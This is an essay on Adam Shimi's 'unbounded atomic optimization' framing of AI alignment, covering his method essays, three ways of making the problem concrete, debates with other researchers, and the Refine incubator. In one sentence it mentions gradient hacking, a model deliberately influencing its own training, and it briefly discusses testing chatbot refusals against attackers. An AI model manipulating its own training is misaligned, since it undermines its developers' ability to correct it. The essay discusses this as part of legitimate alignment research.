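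A year later, in *Conjecture*, a post for the company's second anniversary, Leahy (2024) wrote that the company was "all in on CoEm" and had its first business customers. Leahy now described the systems as hybrids of language models and ordinary software that would perform simple steps with perfect accuracy. The post included no test results, and perfect accuracy would be evidence that a system is reliable, not that its capabilities are limited. In November 2026, the company's website (Conjecture's *Ensuring a good future with advanced AI systems*) still listed Cognitive Emulation as its research agenda, but the newest article there was a December 2024 plan for "Cognitive Software".

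## Sorting research with the abstraction, and how it was received

Cognitive Emulation is one of many research programmes that try to make alignment concrete enough to work on. Shimi also proposed using UAO to sort such programmes and come up with new ones. This use grew out of several essays on how researchers can learn about a danger that doesn't exist yet.

### Essays on method

In 2021, Shimi compared alignment to curing a disease that hasn't appeared yet. Doctors would have no patients to examine and no way to test a drug. Scientists usually check their models against the world, and engineers usually try things until something works, but neither method applies directly to alignment. Shimi wanted alignment researchers to borrow methods from any field that could help, including theoretical computer science, where people learn a lot by proving that one problem is at least as hard as another.

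In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, Shimi (2022) wouldn't bet on any existing alignment proposal but thought many of them contained part of an answer. The title comes from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who envied a friend's gift for making mistakes "mostly in the right direction". Copernicus's Sun-centred astronomy was one such mistake, since it at first predicted observations less well than the system it replaced. Shimi later called UAO a productive mistake too.

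In a June 2022 post for Conjecture on epistemological vigilance, Shimi listed six assumptions that scientists and engineers often make without noticing. Epistemological vigilance is the habit of stating and questioning such assumptions.

| Usual assumption | Why it may fail in alignment |
|---|---|
| Boundedness: engineers can estimate the largest force they must deal with | Nobody knows a useful limit on how much an AI could change the world |
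| Direct access: researchers can experiment on the thing itself | In 2022, AI as powerful as they feared didn't exist |
| Iteration: they can fail safely and try again | The first failure may be a catastrophe |
| Relaxed ergodicity: averaging over what a system could do now gives a good estimate of what it will do later | Strong optimization makes very unlikely states of the world likely |
| Closedness: researchers can study the thing apart from its surroundings | A strong optimizer may exploit whatever their model leaves out |
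| Newtonian reaction: an intervention has a straightforward effect | The system may reach the same result another way, as a cancer can when a drug blocks one of its signalling pathways |

The failures make each other worse. If nobody can limit the damage from a first attempt, trial and error isn't safe, so researchers can't wait for powerful AI to arrive and then experiment on it. The terms "unbounded" and "atomic" correspond roughly to the failures of boundedness and iteration.

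Two days before the UAO post, Shimi published an essay on pluralism, the pursuit of several lines of research at once. He distinguished four levels: one researcher using several methods, a field trying several approaches to the same version of a problem, a field working on several versions of the problem, and a field working on several different problems. Shimi expected the most benefit from several approaches and several versions. Working on different problems is riskier, because researchers may drift towards the easy ones.

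Each version of a problem is an operationalization, which makes the problem concrete by adding assumptions. Shimi illustrates the benefits of having several with an example from the historian of science Hasok Chang. Nineteenth-century chemists knew that 1 gram of hydrogen combines with 8 grams of oxygen to make water, but they couldn't count the atoms. If the formula for water is HO, an oxygen atom weighs 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom. If it is H₂O, with two hydrogen atoms for each oxygen atom, an oxygen atom weighs 16 times as much. Chemists therefore couldn't work out either the formula or the weight without already knowing the other.

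Chemists escaped the circle by working with atoms in several ways at once. Some relied on weights, and others on volumes of gas, electrolysis, or which parts of a compound could replace each other. Each approach needed some doubtful extra assumption. But the approaches had different strengths, and by the 1860s chemists could combine enough of them to agree on essentially the modern formulas.

The comparison makes alignment research look slightly better placed than it is. The chemists were all studying the same water and could keep testing their systems on it. But researchers who expect AI to consist of neural networks are predicting a different machine from those who expect it to copy the brain's algorithms. If developers build only one of these machines, work on the other is useful only as far as it also applies to the one they build.

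### Three ways to make the problem concrete

To treat several operationalizations as versions of one problem, researchers need a statement of that problem that assumes none of them. Shimi's UAO post for Conjecture offers UAO as that statement, since it doesn't specify what does the optimizing. The post draws a comparison with types in programming. If x could be any kind of data, a program can't do much with it, but if x must be a number, the program can do arithmetic. Extra assumptions similarly give alignment researchers more to work with, though the assumptions may be wrong.

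Shimi gives three ways of adding them. Researchers can specify how the AI works. "Prosaic" alignment assumes neural networks trained by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the numbers in a network to reduce its errors. Steve Byrnes instead assumes that developers will reproduce the learning algorithms of the human neocortex. In Critch's scenario, the economy does the optimizing, which Shimi nicknames "unbounded atomic capitalism".

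The extra detail lets researchers ask new questions. For example, some look for concrete ways a neural network could do gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately influences its own training. The prosaic assumption has held up well so far, since today's leading models are neural networks. Christiano had argued that a solution for neural networks should also capture some of the hard parts of aligning other kinds of AI, so the work might have been useful even if the assumption had failed.

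Another way is to leave the machine unspecified and study one possible remedy in the abstract. Shimi's examples include Wentworth's search for what Wentworth calls "True Names", mathematical definitions that keep working under any amount of optimization. Wentworth explains the idea in *Why Agent Foundations?* with a device that leaks a radio signal. Its designers make sure that the leak has zero correlation with the secret signals inside, but a clever eavesdropper still extracts information with more advanced statistics. They should have required zero mutual information, which for a secret X and a leak Y is

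I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) p(y))].

Suppose the secret is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the device leaks its square. The correlation between the secret and the leak is zero because the positive and negative values cancel out. Yet an eavesdropper who receives a 0 knows the secret exactly, and one who receives a 1 can rule out 0. The mutual information is about 0.92 bits, out of the 1.58 bits needed to identify the secret. If the mutual information were zero, no analysis of the leak could reveal anything about the secret.

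Wentworth hopes for a similarly robust definition of human values, or of something that reliably points to them. An AI could then optimize for what people want instead of a proxy. Wentworth also works on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different minds tend to arrive at many of the same concepts. If it is true, such definitions would be easier to find. In April 2022, Shimi was still unsure whether it was.

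Shimi's list of assumptions also helps identify a limit of the radio example. Zero mutual information makes the radio signal useless to an eavesdropper, but the eavesdropper can still bribe an engineer for the information. A True Name is robust only if it covers every route an optimizer might take, so researchers still have to question the assumption of closedness.

Researchers can also start from a tool and state the problem in whatever form the tool handles best. Vanessa Kosoy uses computational learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can learn from limited data and computing power. Kosoy assumes that the AI is a learner that updates probabilities and seeks reward, but makes far fewer assumptions than prosaic alignment does. This approach can fail if the tool is only superficially connected to alignment, or if it turns alignment into another problem that nobody can solve.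 Shimi suggests looking at how much the field the tool comes from has achieved and whether the translated problem is any easier.

Shimi places Byrnes and Critch in two of these groups each. Byrnes makes an assumption about the machine and starts from neuroscience, while Critch makes an assumption about the mechanism and starts from the study of social structures. The scheme is therefore better for identifying what a project assumes than for sorting researchers into separate groups. It can also suggest new projects, since researchers can look for a machine, remedy or tool that nobody has tried.

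### Solving a bounded problem instead

Shimi warns that an operationalization can turn into a different problem without anybody noticing. Some researchers who want to ground alignment in machine learning end up solving "purely bounded optimization problems", without explaining how their results would help against UAO. Suppose a team trains a chatbot to refuse 99.9% of a fixed list of 10,000 dangerous requests. This may well make the product safer, but the test is bounded by the list, so the score is weak evidence of what would happen if somebody kept inventing new requests.

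Small experiments are still compatible with the warning, and Shimi's own idea of productive mistakes allows for them. A team could use the chatbot to find out how the failure rate changes as attackers try harder, as long as it has an argument that connects the small problem to the large one.

The comparison of problems in Shimi's 2021 essay makes this more precise. If an operationalization is a special case of UAO, a method that works against every form of UAO also works in the special case, and a proof that the special case is unsolvable rules out a fully general solution. But a solution to the special case doesn't necessarily solve the general problem. Prosaic researchers could therefore show that a general solution is impossible by proving that neural networks can't be aligned, but if they find a way to align neural networks, they still need a separate argument that it works for automated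 economies. They may not need a general solution if neural networks are the only dangerous optimizers anybody builds.

### The exchange about agent foundations

One reader objected to how Shimi classified the early work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Shimi had written that this work assumed a hand-written program just good enough to improve itself slightly, which would lead to an intelligence explosion. The reader replied that agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents and goals are, doesn't depend on such assumptions, and that its purpose is to find concepts that help people think about agents in a very loose sense.

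Shimi thanked the reader for making this weakness explicit and admitted that the description might be completely wrong. But Shimi still suspected that the old picture of a self-improving program had influenced which questions people asked, and that people who came to the field by other routes asked slightly different ones.

Both of them may be right. Some of MIRI's early work used Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. The theorem is true however developers build AI, but someone who expects programs to rewrite themselves seems to have a more urgent reason to ask whether a program can prove that its rewritten self is trustworthy.

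*Why Agent Foundations?* supports the reader on the main point. Wentworth starts with an AI trained on people's labels of its actions as good or bad, not one written by hand. The labels are an imperfect proxy, so they fail under strong optimization, and the search for something more robust leads to questions about what goals and optimization are. Agent foundations therefore fits better among the abstract approaches than among those that specify a machine. Wentworth's route also ends in a question about how abstraction works, which somewhat supports Shimi's suspicion that people who arrive by different routes ask different questions.

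### Aligning AI and aligning a society

Flint had asked how aligning an AI differs from aligning other systems. Governments try to align societies by setting up property rights and courts, and founders try to align companies through incentives. People align their own behaviour by forming habits, such as switching off the lights when they leave a room. Breeders align a population of dogs to the goal of hunting well.

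Shimi answers that only AI combines unboundedness with atomicity. In Flint's other cases, the changes may add up to a lot, but they happen slowly enough for people to correct them. Shimi compares these changes to building a cathedral, where masons could see cracks develop over decades and repair them.

Flint instead thought the main difference was the precision that AI alignment demands, after considering speed, self-modification and races between developers, among other things. A legislator can write a good law without an exact theory of agency, but somebody who designs an agent from scratch may need one. Flint also pointed out that if speed were the main difference, most work on AI alignment should apply to governments and economies too, where the same problem would be less acute.

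Shimi's answer works well for dogs, because breeders can see how each litter turns out before they choose the next parents. It works less well for societies. Shimi says that people can correct societies because they change slowly, but he also counts failure to coordinate as a cause of atomicity, and people can fail to coordinate for decades. Climate change is slow and visible, and people know broadly what would limit it, yet stopping it requires agreement among many governments and companies that gain from the activities that cause it. In June, Shimi had named climate science, along with the prevention of nuclear war and biological disasters, as a field where mistakes may be too dangerous to risk.

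Some of these cases still differ from UAO because they are bounded. Climate scientists can estimate how much warming a given amount of emissions will cause, so the harm isn't unlimited in Shimi's sense. But an economy is harder to exclude. Flint's first non-AI example is an economy with property rights, and in Critch's scenario, an economy of automated firms becomes impossible to stop. If that scenario counts as UAO, the important difference is whether an economy depends on people's work.

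Flint's idea of alignment makes the distinction even less clear. He looks for interventions with lasting effects, such as changing a country's trade rules, because the system corrects for smaller ones. But a bad rule can last for the same reasons as a good one, especially once powerful companies depend on it.

Shimi accepts that economics and similar fields can help with alignment but considers the AI problem "qualitatively different". The claim is plausible for a machine that acts too fast for people to follow, but much less plausible where the obstacle is coordination, because economists and political scientists already study why groups fail to stop things that harm them.

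### Readers, Refine and the call for more approaches

The UAO post got 75 points in LessWrong votes and three comments, including Shimi's reply about agent foundations. Conjecture's essay on language models as simulators, published five weeks later, got 719 points. The name "UAO" doesn't seem to have become widely used, though the reader who disliked the word "atomic" was using the concept.

The idea got a more thorough trial in Refine, an incubator that Shimi ran at Conjecture in 2022 to produce researchers with radically new agendas of their own. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, published that November, Shimi wrote that the sessions had mostly consisted of discussing UAO and epistemological vigilance and giving feedback on ideas. By its original goal, the programme scored 0 out of 5:

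- Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, which weren't radically different from existing ones.
- One was still developing an idea.
- One had found a neglected way of helping the field grow.
- One wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

The participants were much happier with Refine than that score suggests, and all of them said they would highly recommend it. Together they published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that participants had gained a deep understanding of the problem. One commenter who had discussed the programme with Shimi thought the score was too harsh, because even a very good incubator would mostly produce variations on existing approaches.

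Shimi blamed the result partly on recruitment. Conjecture had advertised on websites and chat groups that alignment researchers already used, so it was unlikely to attract a linguist or a sociologist. The teaching could also have been better, and Shimi wished the programme had started with an overview of existing research and exercises in finding flaws in models of alignment.

UAO was meant to help people derive new operationalizations, and Refine is the closest thing to a test of whether it does. The result is mildly discouraging, and suggests that UAO is better at explaining why alignment might be hard than at giving people something new to try. But Refine was a short course with five people and no comparison group, so the result isn't conclusive.

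Conjecture planned no further cohorts. Shimi had come to doubt the goal of training new researchers, since it leaves the hardest questions for them to answer later. Shimi went back to Conjecture's epistemology team, which was trying to work out why alignment is hard and what to do about it. Organizers of SERI MATS, a larger training programme, also received ideas from Shimi, including the value of productive mistakes, and a reading list on the history of science.

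In April 2023, an open letter urged those organizers to teach more philosophy of science. Its writer cited Shimi's list of difficulties as one reason independent alignment researchers need it. But in the discussion that followed, the writer disagreed with Shimi's call for "far more" approaches to alignment, arguing that with little time and money available, the field should develop perhaps five to seven, or even fewer. The writer thought three or four sound approaches used together would cover almost all the complexity of human values. One of the organizers disagreed less strongly with Shimi and saw some chance that the field needed radically new ideas.

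Combining a few approaches makes sense only if they have different weaknesses. If they all assume the same limit on how hard an AI can optimize, combining them won't help when an AI exceeds that limit. Researchers could use Shimi's list of assumptions to check for such shared weaknesses even if the field never produced another new approach.
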